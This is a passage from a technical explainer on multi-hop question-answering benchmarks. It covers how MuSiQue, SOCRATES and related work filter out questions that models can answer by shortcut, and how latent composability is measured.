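Longer chains can make the problem worse. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, and can guess the last hop without the earlier answers with probability r. If the hops are independent, following a chain of k hops succeeds with probability

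pᵏ

while the shortcut succeeds with probability r, however long the chain is. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, following the chain is better for two hops (64% against 50%), roughly equal for three (51%), and worse for four (41%). A model trained on the four-hop questions would have good reason to learn the shortcut. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted questions for which r is less than pᵏ.

### How MuSiQue filters its questions

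MuSiQue has 24,814 questions of two to four hops, made by joining single-hop questions from five existing datasets. It requires that a model be unable to answer any step without the text, and unable to answer a later step when the name from an earlier step is hidden. In the Miu Miu example, the hidden-name test would ask "Where did ___ study?" with the passages supplied. If a model still answers "University of Milan", the second hop doesn't depend on the first.

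The procedure has eight steps:

1. **Remove bad single-hop questions.** Five trained models try each question, and it goes if none of them gets even part of the answer. Questions with very short or very long passages go too.
2. **Find pairs that fit together.** The answer to one question must be a named entity in the other, and the two must have different passages. Three automatic checks confirm that the name refers to the same entity in both.
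3. **Remove disconnected pairs.** Two models try the first question without any text, and the pair stays only if their average F1 is below 0.5. Two models then try the second question with the connecting name hidden, using its own passage and nine distractors. The pair stays if their average F1 is at most 0.25, or if it is at most 0.75 and they don't always identify the right passage.
4. **Build longer chains** from the surviving pairs. No bridge entity may appear in more than 25 questions, and no single-hop question in more than 100.
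5. **Separate the training and test data.** No test question shares a single-hop question, an intermediate or final answer, or a supporting passage with the training set.
6. **Add distractors**, up to a total of 20 passages. The search for them uses the single-hop questions with the intermediate answers removed. It covers only passages that support other single-hop questions, so that distractors don't look different from real evidence.
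7. **Write the final question.** Crowd workers turn each chain into one natural question and discard it if the connecting names refer to different things. They discarded about 8%.
8. **Add an unanswerable twin.** The program picks one hop and makes sure that its answer appears in none of the passages. The question stays the same.

The models in step 3 were never trained on the questions they were used to test. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed, compared with 74.5% of the first questions, so hiding the connecting name was by far the stricter test. It was still imperfect, because 21% of the later steps failed when Trivedi and colleagues repeated the test on the finished validation set with newly trained models.

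The table compares the result with the two older benchmarks by F1 score. Each model was trained on about 20,000 questions from the relevant benchmark.

| Who answers, and from what | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all passages | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model, all passages | 74.9 | 79.5 | 47.3 |
| Model, supporting passages only separately | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Model, one passage | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
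| Model, all passages but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model, question but no passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

The score of 50.1 without the question reflects particularly badly on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A model could also identify that benchmark's supporting passages without seeing the question, with an F1 of 92.0, so the distractors must have looked different from the evidence. The corresponding F1 on MuSiQue was 0.0, but it rose to 66.4 when Trivedi and colleagues took the distractors from all of Wikipedia instead, which is a good reason for step 6.

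MuSiQue reduced disconnected reasoning by less than the drop in its score to 37.8 suggests, because the same model's score with all the passages also fell, to 47.3. Disconnected reasoning could therefore still account for up to 80% of the model's score, the same share as on 2WikiMultiHopQA and somewhat less than HotpotQA's 92%. MuSiQue's advantage is that a system matching the human score of 78.0 would be 40 points above the disconnected score, whereas on HotpotQA the difference would be 16.

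Trivedi and colleagues also rebuilt the benchmark without some of the steps:

| Version of MuSiQue | One passage | All passages but no question | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete procedure | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without step 3 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Random split instead of step 5 | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

Without step 3, the ordinary model is barely better than one that reads a single passage. The comparison is slightly imperfect because a language model wrote the questions for that version, while people wrote the originals. The filter also used the same kind of model as the later tests, so some of the drop may reflect that model's weaknesses. Trivedi and colleagues checked this with an older type of network, which did even worse (13.6 on MuSiQue, 51.0 on HotpotQA), but an older network would do poorly on harder questions anyway.

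The random split weakened the benchmark more than the missing filter did. Many MuSiQue questions share their last hop, so a model that has seen that hop in training can repeat the answer without following the new chain. A template benchmark will have the same problem if, for example, the triplet about Prada's university ends chains in both the training and test sets.

The unanswerable twins make the remaining shortcuts much less useful. A model gets no credit for a pair unless it correctly decides whether each version has enough information. This rule lowered the one-passage model's test score from 35.7 to 2.3 and the best multi-passage model's from 52.3 to 34.8. Part of each drop comes from the stricter scoring, since a model guessing at random gets both decisions right only a quarter of the time. One of the builders checked 50 examples by hand and found 45 labeled correctly, so roughly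 one label in ten may be wrong.

Newer pipelines use a language model to filter questions. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, have one model write questions from related passages and another reject any question that a single passage can answer. The second model gives feedback with each rejection, and the first tries again. About 80% of 600 questions passed for each of two document collections. People then read 100 from each and judged 91 and 85 to be multi-hop, so this check alone leaves roughly one question in ten with a shortcut.

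### Removing passages from the tested model

All of these filters use one set of models to judge questions for another. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, a version of HotpotQA that mixes 24 languages within its questions and passages, point out that the need for a passage depends on the model. If a model already knows a fact, it doesn't need the text. They define the necessity of hop h for a given model and question as

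Nₕ = (1 if the model is right with all the evidence, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is right without the evidence for hop h, otherwise 0)

The value is 1 if removing the passage turns a right answer into a wrong one, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if the model does better without the passage.

For a two-hop question, a builder can run the test with both passages, with each one alone, and with neither. Distractors should take the place of whatever is missing, so that the amount of text stays the same. The chain gain is the score with both passages minus the best of the other three scores. Suppose a model answers 100 questions like this:

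| Supporting passages supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Both | 80 |
| Only the one that identifies the bridge entity | 35 |
| Only the one that contains the answer | 55 |
| Neither | 30 |

The chain gain is 80 − 55 = 25 points. Subtracting only the score with neither passage would give 50 points and hide that the answer passage alone is often sufficient.

Even 25 is a high estimate, because the model may solve different questions under different conditions. Suppose 63 of the 100 are correct in at least one of the three runs with missing passages. Then the gain calculated question by question is 80 − 63 = 17. That figure is never higher than the one from the averages, and is the better one to report if the builder has kept the individual answers. If the model makes several attempts at each question, some answers will be right by luck, so each run needs the same number of attempts.

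A model can follow both hops and still have a low chain gain. For example, it may read in one passage that Prada founded Miu Miu and recall from training where she studied, so it doesn't need the second passage.

### When the model already knows the facts

The models in the HotpotQA and MuSiQue experiments had memorised relatively few facts, so removing a passage usually left them without the fact they needed. Current models have memorised many of the facts in Wikipedia. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on public figures and found that they recalled gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time. They recognised less prominent figures about as reliably as the others, even in the third with the fewest page views. To measure how much memorised facts affect a model's answers, the study replaced each real name with an invented one and compared the two sets of answers.

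*FondueQA* (Frey, November 2026) tests what models do when one of the supporting documents is missing. Each fact appears in only one document, so deleting that document removes the fact from the text. In an ordinary benchmark, a distractor may repeat the missing fact, which makes the removal test uninformative. Because *FondueQA* is new, models are also less likely to have seen its questions in training.

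Models filled in missing facts more successfully when those facts concerned popular entities. A benchmark about famous people therefore tends to have a smaller chain gain than one about obscure people, even if the questions have the same structure. Builders who compare two benchmarks, or two relations within one, need entities of similar popularity in each.

Frey also found that the document identifying the bridge entity can be more useful than the one containing the answer. This is the reverse of the older HotpotQA pattern, where the answer passage was often enough by itself. One likely reason is that a model that learns the bridge entity's name can recall the second fact from memory, but with only the answer document, it may not know which entity the question is about.

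Some models could recall a fact when asked for it alone but failed to use it when the supplied text contained only the rest of the evidence. This was most common when the text contained plausible competing entities, which lowered exact-match scores by up to 15 points. For example, a model may know where Prada studied but choose another designer's university because it appears in the passages.

Competing entities could raise the chain gain without changing what the model knows, because they would make it easier to mislead when a passage is missing. If they reduced the answer-passage score in the example above from 55 to 40, and the score with both passages stayed at 80, the gain would rise from 25 to 40. So a builder should also ask the model for each single fact without supplying text, and report the chain gain separately for questions whose facts the model does and doesn't know.

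The older remedies need updating too. Masking an entity's name doesn't work if the model can identify the entity from the surrounding text. One of WikiHop's masked sentences describes Mumbai as the most populous city in "MASK7", which any current model will recognise as India. When questions have unanswerable twins, a model can be marked wrong for giving the true answer from memory, so the instructions have to limit it to answers supported by the passages.

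MuSiQue's third step is out of date for the same reason. It removed first hops that models from around 2020 could answer without text, and for simplicity it didn't apply that test to later hops. Filtering with a current model would remove many more questions. Rerunning the filter with each new model would fix this, but each model would then be tested on a different set of questions. A fixed set, filtered with the strongest model available when it is built, keeps scores comparable, as long as the builder also publishes each model's scores with passages removed.

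### Whether a model really took the shortcut

The single-passage experiments show how many HotpotQA questions have a shortcut, but a model that reads every passage may still follow the chain. A person who read all ten passages would probably notice that Prada founded Miu Miu, even if only one university was mentioned.

Jiang and Bansal's fake passages are better evidence about a particular model, because the same system answers the same question with and without them. A system that had identified Tata Consultancy Services would have little reason to answer "Delhi". When the one-hop system got a question right originally but wrong with the fakes, its new answer included text from a fake passage 96.3% of the time. On some questions, it might still have followed the chain but confused the right passage with one of several near-copies. But the second system, which differed only in being trained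 to mark evidence, lost 9 points instead of 16, which fits the shortcut explanation better. The systems date from 2019, so these results don't show how often a current model takes the shortcut.

Despite this reply, the benchmark score alone doesn't show that a model followed the chain. In the worked example, suppose that 60 of the 80 correct answers were also correct in a run with at least one passage missing. The model could have reached those 60 by following the chain or by skipping it, and only the other 20 show that both passages made a difference. To show more than that about a particular model, a researcher has to change the passages and check whether its answers change as they would if it followed the chain. For instance, if the passage about Miu Miu named a different founder, the answer should become that person's university.

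## Shortcuts when a model answers from memory

A closed-book test has no passages to remove or rewrite. Any shortcut comes from the model's training, and the builder usually can't see the training text, so they have to test for each possible shortcut indirectly.

### Four ways to skip a hop

**The head and the answer often appear together.** One MQuAKE question asks where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters. The chain goes from Fanta to the Coca-Cola Company to Atlanta. A model trained on many texts that contain both "Fanta" and "Atlanta" can answer correctly without identifying the company.

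**A model can be right by giving the most common answer for the relation.** The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics four times, more than any other country, so a model that ignores Johansson and names the most frequent host gets the question about her right.

**Another relation leads to the same answer.** Johansson was also born in the United States. A model that answers as if the question were about her birthplace recalls only one fact about her, which is true but not part of the chain.

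**A name can contain the bridge entity or the answer.** "Who is the governor of the state where the University of Washington is located?" is written as a two-hop question, but the university's name contains the bridge entity, Washington. If the question asks only for the state, the name contains the answer. Miami University, which is in Ohio, makes a better test because its name doesn't include the state.

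A single question can allow several of these shortcuts. The Johansson question allows the first three, since her name and "United States" also appear together in many texts. Each shortcut has its own check, but none of the checks catches every case.

| Shortcut | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Head and answer seen together | Count the documents that contain both names | Other wordings, such as "American" for "United States" |
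| Commonest answer | Ask the question without the head entity | Guesses that need a hint from the head's name |
| Another relation with the same answer | Look for a direct link in the graph | Facts that the graph lacks |
| Revealing name | Search each name for the names of later entities | Names that only suggest a country or language |

### Early evidence from single facts

Researchers first measured these shortcuts on single facts, using BERT and similar models. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) tested whether BERT's answers on LAMA came from stored facts or from guesses based on names. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. But it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, who were also French-speaking actors.

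LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") is a harder subset of LAMA, made with two filters. The first deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as with Apple and the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter is for people's names. For a question about Jean Marais's native language, BERT completes the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language", then the same sentence for "Marais". If French is among the top three answers for either name, the filter deletes the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

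The smaller version of BERT scored 29.2% on the original questions, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. About three quarters of the drop came from the first filter, which doesn't use BERT. The second filter uses BERT's own associations, so it was likely to remove questions that BERT does well on. Poerner and colleagues also tested a BERT that received each subject as a vector learned from Wikipedia instead of a spelled-out name. Its score fell only slightly, from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the remaining questions don't seem to have been harder in some other way.

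*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) examines the shortcut of giving a relation's most common answers. It introduces a dataset called WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA but uses every answer to a relation equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its questions on average in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. The larger BERT's answers were almost as concentrated in WIKI-UNI as in LAMA. The five answers it gave most often covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

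They then hid the subject, leaving the prompt "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, BERT's answers without a subject had a correlation above 0.6 with its answers to the full prompts, so the wording alone predicted much of the distribution of answers. The wording could also raise the score for the wrong reason. For facts about where someone worked, the prompt "used to work in" scored 11% and "was born in" scored 40%, because "was born in" happened to draw out the cities that were common in the answer key.

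BERT's answers on WIKI-UNI must depend partly on the subject, because it scores 16.5% and always giving the most common answer would score under 2%. A matching distribution doesn't rule this out, since a model could name Paris and London in their usual proportions and still assign them to the right people.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how much each habit affects the answers. They counted how often names appear in the same sentence in BERT's training text, and compared the two names that appear most often with each subject. For the browser Safari, these are Apple (269 sentences) and Google (256). They also wrote prompts that change the meaning but keep the type of answer, such as "[X] is not the capital of [Y]". In one example, the model still completes this with "France"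 when the subject is Paris.

In the smaller BERT, being the object that appeared most often with the subject raised an object's chance of being the answer by about 19 percentage points. Being the most common object for the wording raised it by 12 points, and having appeared in exactly that sentence during training raised it by 3. These estimates come from existing text and assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the answers. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

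All these models are tiny by current standards, and a model that knows a fact doesn't need to guess it, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to current models. But on latent two-hop questions, a current model may know both facts and still have to guess because it fails to combine them before it has to answer.

### Compositional Celebrities

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the problem's best-known name, the "compositionality gap", in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested the GPT-3 family on Compositional Celebrities, a set of 8,693 two-hop questions that combine facts about famous people with encyclopedic knowledge. The models consistently failed questions even when they could answer each hop separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the finding on newer models, including Llama 3, and on a wider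 range of tasks.

The compositionality gap measures how often a model gets both single facts right but the combined question wrong. It can be a share of all questions or only of those where the model knows both facts. Suppose a model knows both facts behind 50 of 100 questions and gets the combined question wrong for 20 of those 50. The gap is 40% of the questions it could have combined, but 20% of all questions. The first figure is more useful because it equals 100% minus composability, which is 60% here.

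Celebrities are a poor choice of head entity because so much has been written about them. A later search of one public corpus found the head and the answer together for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%). A correct answer on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of composition, and a later model could narrow the gap just by remembering more associations. The gap itself still stands, because if association helped the models with some questions, their scores overstate their ability to combine facts.

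MQuAKE has the same weakness. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 of its chains, split equally among two, three and four hops, and searched Wikipedia for the head and answer of each. The two names appeared together at least once for more than two thirds of the chains, and over 10,000 times for some.

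They also looked for traces of the shortcut inside GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They identified the neurons that mattered most for each single-hop question and measured how many of them also mattered for the multi-hop question. The overlap was 3.4% for pairs that appeared together at most ten times and 2.9% for pairs that appeared together more often. The direction of this difference is consistent with familiar pairs letting the model skip steps, but the difference is very small.

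### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

Sohee Yang and the co-authors of the 2024 study of latent hops followed it with a benchmark designed to block these routes. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call it SOCRATES, a loose acronym for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". The procedure is, in outline:

1. **Choose the relations.** The pairs of relations should connect heads and answers that have little reason to appear in the same text. Sixteen templates turn the chains into prompts.
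2. **Search for co-occurrence.** A program looks for the head and the answer together in 4.8 billion documents, which stand in for the models' hidden training data. It discards the question if it finds them.
3. **Remove guessable answers and revealing names.** This covers cases like the University of Washington, where part of one name matches another.
4. **Blank out parts of the prompt.** If a model still gives the right answer, its answer to the full question doesn't count as evidence of composition.

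The filtering removed roughly 93% of the candidates, reducing about 100,000 cases to 7,232. At that rate, producing a few thousand questions requires tens of thousands of candidates.

The idea for the last step comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, who had 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata. One of them is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tried two shortened versions on each model:

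- "The spouse of the performer is", without the head entity. A model that still names Yoko Ono is probably giving a generally popular answer.
- "The spouse of Imagine is", without the first relation. A model that names Yoko Ono here may be relying on a link between the song and her name.

A prompt was dropped for a given model if the model answered either blanked version correctly. This removed between 10% and 14% of each model's prompts, with the most removed for Llama 3 70B, the largest model. SOCRATES uses the same first blanked version but a different second one.

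The second version can discard real two-hop answers. A model could treat the nonsensical phrase "the spouse of Imagine" as meaning the spouse of the person who performed the song, which would require identifying John Lennon. The first version is safer in this respect because nothing in the prompt leads to Lennon. Both versions can also miss guesses, since a model may respond differently to an odd sentence than to a normal one. Because each model guesses different answers, each is scored on a different set of questions, which can bias the comparison.

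### The composability formula

The formula leaves out the questions that a model can answer from a blanked prompt. For the rest,

composability = (questions where both single facts and the two-hop answer are right) ÷ (questions where both single facts are right)

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions and recalls both facts needed for 600 of them. It can answer 40 of those 600 from a blanked prompt, so they are excluded, leaving 560. If it gets 56 of the 560 right, its latent composability is 56 ÷ 560 = 10%. Its ordinary accuracy would be calculated over all 1,000 questions, and would also count the 40 excluded answers and any lucky answers to questions whose facts it doesn't recall.

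Dividing by the number of known questions avoids penalising a model for ignorance. But a model with little knowledge is then judged mostly on famous facts, which may be easier to combine. Two models with the same composability may therefore have correctly answered questions of different difficulty, so it is worth reporting the number of known questions alongside the percentage.

A fact counts as "known" if the model correctly answers a single-hop question about it, but the model can do this by word association. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models tend to learn which words occur together in a text rather than the fact it states. This is often enough for a simple question, but not for tasks that need the fact in another form. Some failures that the formula attributes to composition could therefore be failures to learn one of the facts properly.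 Asking each single-hop question in several wordings, and with its subject blanked out, would catch some of these cases.

### What the score of 7.6% hides

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. GPT-4o, one of the strongest, had a latent composability of 7.6%, compared with 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. Problems such as badly worded questions or wrong answer keys can't explain the low latent score, because GPT-4o could answer nearly all of the same kinds of question by taking the steps one at a time.

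These results were published in 2025 but come from 2024 models. Later models do better on other sets of two-hop questions, such as the one in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*.

The 7.6% figure is misleading even for GPT-4o, because the model's composability varied widely with the type of bridge entity. It was 5.7% when the bridge was a year and 84.5% when it was a country. The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions (96%), as in the Johansson question, and a country or something else in the other 257.

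If all 257 of the other questions had country bridges, and GPT-4o knew all the facts, the average would be

0.964 × 5.7% + 0.036 × 84.5% = 8.5%

The published figure is a little lower, presumably because some of the 257 have other bridges and because the score leaves out facts that GPT-4o doesn't know. Even if GPT-4o had answered every country question correctly, the average in this calculation would have risen by only about half a point.

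With equal weight for the two types, the same results give

(5.7% + 84.5%) ÷ 2 = 45%

The same answers from the same model give a composability of either 7.6% or 45%, depending on how the average is weighted. Neither figure is more correct, because the mix of questions reflects which candidates survived the filters, not how often people need each kind of reasoning. A reader who saw only the 7.6% would conclude that GPT-4o almost never combines facts without writing out its reasoning, although it usually does when the bridge is a country. Reports should give the scores for each bridge type first and state the weights used in any average.

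The country score is also less certain than the year score because it is based on at most 257 questions. Its 95% interval extends at least four points on either side of 84.5%, while the interval for years is well under one point.

### Why countries might be easier than years

A person's name can suggest their country, though it says very little about their birth year. Poerner and colleagues' results with Jean Marais therefore apply to the bridge as much as to the answer. If a question asks for the capital of the country where someone with a typical French name was born, a model can guess France from the name and then needs only one fact. Neither a search for matching strings nor a count of documents that mention both the person and the capital will detect this shortcut. Where the head is a person, a builder could test for it by choosing people whose names don't fit their country.

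Other explanations assume that the models do combine the two hops. Yang and colleagues found the bridge entity in the models' internal states more often for question types with higher composability. This suggests that when the bridge entity is a year, the first hop often fails, even though the model can state the year when asked directly.

Biran and colleagues suggest that the first hop may instead finish too late. A model processes a prompt in a fixed series of layers. In the models they studied, the bridge entity usually became readable in the early layers and the answer in later ones. If the bridge arrives late, the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. To test this, they copied a model's internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. They tried many pairs of layers, and in up to 66% of the failures at least one pair produced the right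 answer. This figure is the share of failures that could be repaired in principle, not an accuracy that a user could obtain.

A third possibility is that models have had less practice with years. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tests a small eight-layer model trained from scratch on invented symbols, so its training data is fully known. The data included all the single facts, but only some also appeared in two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had appeared in such examples. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

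According to the researchers, the upper layers learn to do different things from the two kinds of example. For a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer, and the upper layers only have to output it. For a two-hop question, the upper layers must look up the second fact, which they never learn to do for facts that appear only on their own in training. Training just the upper layers further on those facts, in the form the lower layers would pass on, greatly improved the results.

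Ordinary text may give models much more practice with indirect references to countries than to years. Writers often use phrases like "the president of her home country", but hardly anyone refers to the Olympics of the year in which an actress was born. This would explain the gap between 84.5% and 5.7% without any shortcut. But the explanation extrapolates from a small model trained on symbols, and it places the failure in the second hop, whereas the internal evidence from SOCRATES points more to the first.

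### How far to trust a co-occurrence filter

Finding the head and the answer together doesn't show that a model took a shortcut. Two names can share a document for unrelated reasons, and a model that could use an association may still follow the chain. Some counts are also inflated. One of Ju and colleagues' chains asks which languages the head of government of Rhode Island uses, and "Rhode Island" and "English" appear together 42,754 times in their search. Many of those texts are probably about things like English settlers or English departments. The count for Fanta and Atlanta is 25,834, which is hard to believe but would make sense if the search also matched "Fantasy" and "Fantastic". A strict filter therefore discards many usable questions, and a builder should read a sample of the matches before trusting the totals.

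A document count of zero doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Another of the chains asks for the head of state of the country Jerry Rivers is a citizen of, and the expected answer is Donald Trump. The two names never appear together in either corpus that Ju and colleagues searched, and they use the pair to illustrate a question without a shortcut. But a model trained on English text could easily name Trump for any question about a head of state, whoever Jerry Rivers is. A benchmark needs the blanked prompt as well as the document count, because the count misses this kind of shortcut.

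A search for "United States" also misses texts that describe Johansson as an "American actress", much as WikiHop's check missed the "Polish footballer". Adding aliases, adjectives and translations to the search finds more true matches but also more false ones.

The models' real training data are a bigger unknown. Elazar and colleagues retrained one model, RoBERTa, on text they could search, because its developers hadn't released the original data. Retraining isn't feasible for a model like GPT-4o. A search of 4.8 billion other documents can show that two names appear together on the web, but not that they never appear together in a developer's private collection.

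Random gaps in the search matter little. If the searchable documents include a random 70% of those a model was trained on, the search has a 30% chance of missing a pair that appears together in only one training document. For a pair that appears in five, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The search therefore mostly misses rare pairs, from which a model probably learned little. Counts from different public sources also tend to correlate. Ju and colleagues' counts from Wikipedia had a correlation of 0.74 with those from a sample of Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models.

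Systematic gaps are more worrying. A developer may have trained the model on licensed books and news archives that no public collection contains, or on practice questions generated from Wikidata, which could include the exact chain in the benchmark. Only testing with facts that didn't exist before the test rules this out, which is why *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* uses invented ones.

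*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) filters its Wikidata chains by direct graph links and matching names alone, without corpus counts. It reports that three recent open models combine the facts in 37% to 64% of two-hop chains from memory. This filter takes far less work and needs no access to training text. However, it would let through a pair of names that often appear together but have no link in the graph, so part of the difference from SOCRATES could come from weaker filtering rather than better models.

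Strict filtering also changes what the benchmark measures. The questions people actually ask tend to connect things that someone has already written about together, and filtering removes those first. The remaining questions connect people to events that happened to fall in the same year. A low score on them is good evidence that a model can't derive an unfamiliar combination at once, but much weaker evidence of how often it will fail ordinary users, because a remembered association helps them as much as a derived answer.

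Yang and colleagues also tested models on unfiltered data to measure how much their filtering matters. Latent composability was about three times as high on that data. The simplest interpretation is that two thirds of the correct answers to unfiltered questions came from shortcuts, and some of them surely did.

Other differences between the two sets could also raise the score. Names that appear together tend to be famous, so unfiltered questions involve better-known facts, which a model may find easier to combine without a shortcut. The mix of bridge types can have an even larger effect. GPT-4o scores 5.7% on questions with year bridges and 84.5% on those with country bridges, so a set with 78% year bridges and 22% country bridges would average about 23%, three times the published 7.6%, even if the model used no shortcuts. Anyone repeating the comparison should match the two sets by pair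 of relations and by how well known the entities are, so that only the filter differs.

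## Questions built on invented, edited or number-linked facts

Filtering can remove questions that a model may have memorised, but nobody outside the model's developer can check all of its training text. A builder can avoid this problem by asking for a combination of facts that no training text is likely to contain. The builder can invent the facts, change a real fact, or join two real facts through a number.

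| Design | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, taught by further training | In which city was Russ's spouse born? | The model learns the facts in an unusual way |
| Invented world, supplied as text | Who is the nephew of the friend of David? | It tests reading, not memory |
| Edited facts | Where is the maker of Fanta based, now that PepsiCo makes it? | A wrong answer may only mean that the edit failed |
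| Number links | What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)? | Nobody asks such questions |

### Teaching a model invented facts

The researchers behind *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* invented 693 chains, each with a married couple and the city where one of them was born. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models on all the single facts. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without, so that the models could learn the task. The two-hop questions for the other 243 chains were the test. Every item had 30 wordings, to make the models learn the fact and not just one sentence, so the number of training examples was

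450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580

The models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they were at chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two open models' output, the right city was no more probable than a city taken from another question.

One possible cause is that the model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, so it can't look up the second fact after retrieving the first. If facts were stored in random layers and nothing else were wrong, about half of the chains would be in the right order and accuracy would be around 50%. To test this further, the researchers trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the middle ones, but the models still failed. Next they added a training signal that rewarded the model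 for representing the bridge entity in an intermediate layer. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

### When one of the facts is real

The same models' failure could be a side effect of learning both facts through further training. The researchers therefore made 17 smaller datasets in which only the first fact is invented. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned about Scala's creator in its original training.

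It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. If it got a two-hop question right only when it knew the real fact, its composability was about

20 ÷ 65 = 31%

This is a rough figure, because both percentages are averages over 63 types of question.

The researchers consider this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, since no text about Nadia existed before the experiment. That is convincing for programming languages, but a model could guess some other facts from a name. Another of their examples gives Nadia Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname. A builder who invents people should assign facts to them without regard to their names.

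They do not establish why one real fact makes such a difference. The learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain it. They hypothesize that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay", and training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to do after reading "Hay", but neither teaches it to use this bridge entity when it has only inferred the name internally. Ordinary training text may provide that practice for Scala.

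Models also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of composition because, as the researchers point out, a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a direct link between the two. The experiment's own documents can therefore create the co-occurrence shortcut.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, a small model trained from scratch needed training on the second fact in two-hop examples, but not on the first. This fits the results with real and invented facts, because all 17 datasets put the invented fact first and the real one second. A useful next experiment would test this explanation by reversing the order. If it is right, models should mostly fail when a real fact leads to an invented one.

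The study also tested whether the model represents an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. The researchers replaced the model's internal state for a bridge entity in one question with the state that a different fact had produced for the same entity. Early in training, this swap usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer usually stayed correct, and the model began to answer new two-hop questions at about the same time.

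The proposed remedy is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. A second pass lets the model look up the next fact in the same lower layers that found the bridge entity. With this design, the small model generalised to every type of two-hop question in the test.

However, looping may not be enough in realistic training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies usually train a model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When trained on every token, a looped transformer and a standard one both answered almost no questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-hop examples. Zhang and Chen then designed models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the same form as a word in the prompt. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when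 trained only on answers. When trained on every token, they improved and then got worse, although they still recalled both facts.

Inventing the facts rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the model takes two steps. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added training examples in which the model simply repeats the bridge entity, in effect learning "Hay is Hay". Small models could then combine facts that they had never seen together. They were nearly perfect when each head entity had one possible chain, but got worse as the number of chains rose to nine. Even a model with a single layer could do it, although one layer can't perform two lookups in sequence. The analysis showed that training had created a direct link from the head entity to the answer.

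Longer chains are much harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on chains of two to four hops. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers needed grew linearly.

Small models can fail even with both facts in the prompt, so recall is not the only obstacle. The models in *Physics of Language Models*, published in November 2026, mostly guessed on two-hop birth-year questions, but answered 99.1% to 100% correctly when the prompt stated the year directly. Changing the wording, the type of fact or the architecture didn't solve the problem. These were base models, with no later training in following instructions or reasoning, and each of the largest runs cost about $100,000.

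Larger models can overcome the weakness in the pretraining study, at least when they only have to match entries in a table. In a similar task, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of every possible value for each hop and asked for an immediate answer. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and scored above 75% on four-hop ones.

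### Invented worlds supplied as text

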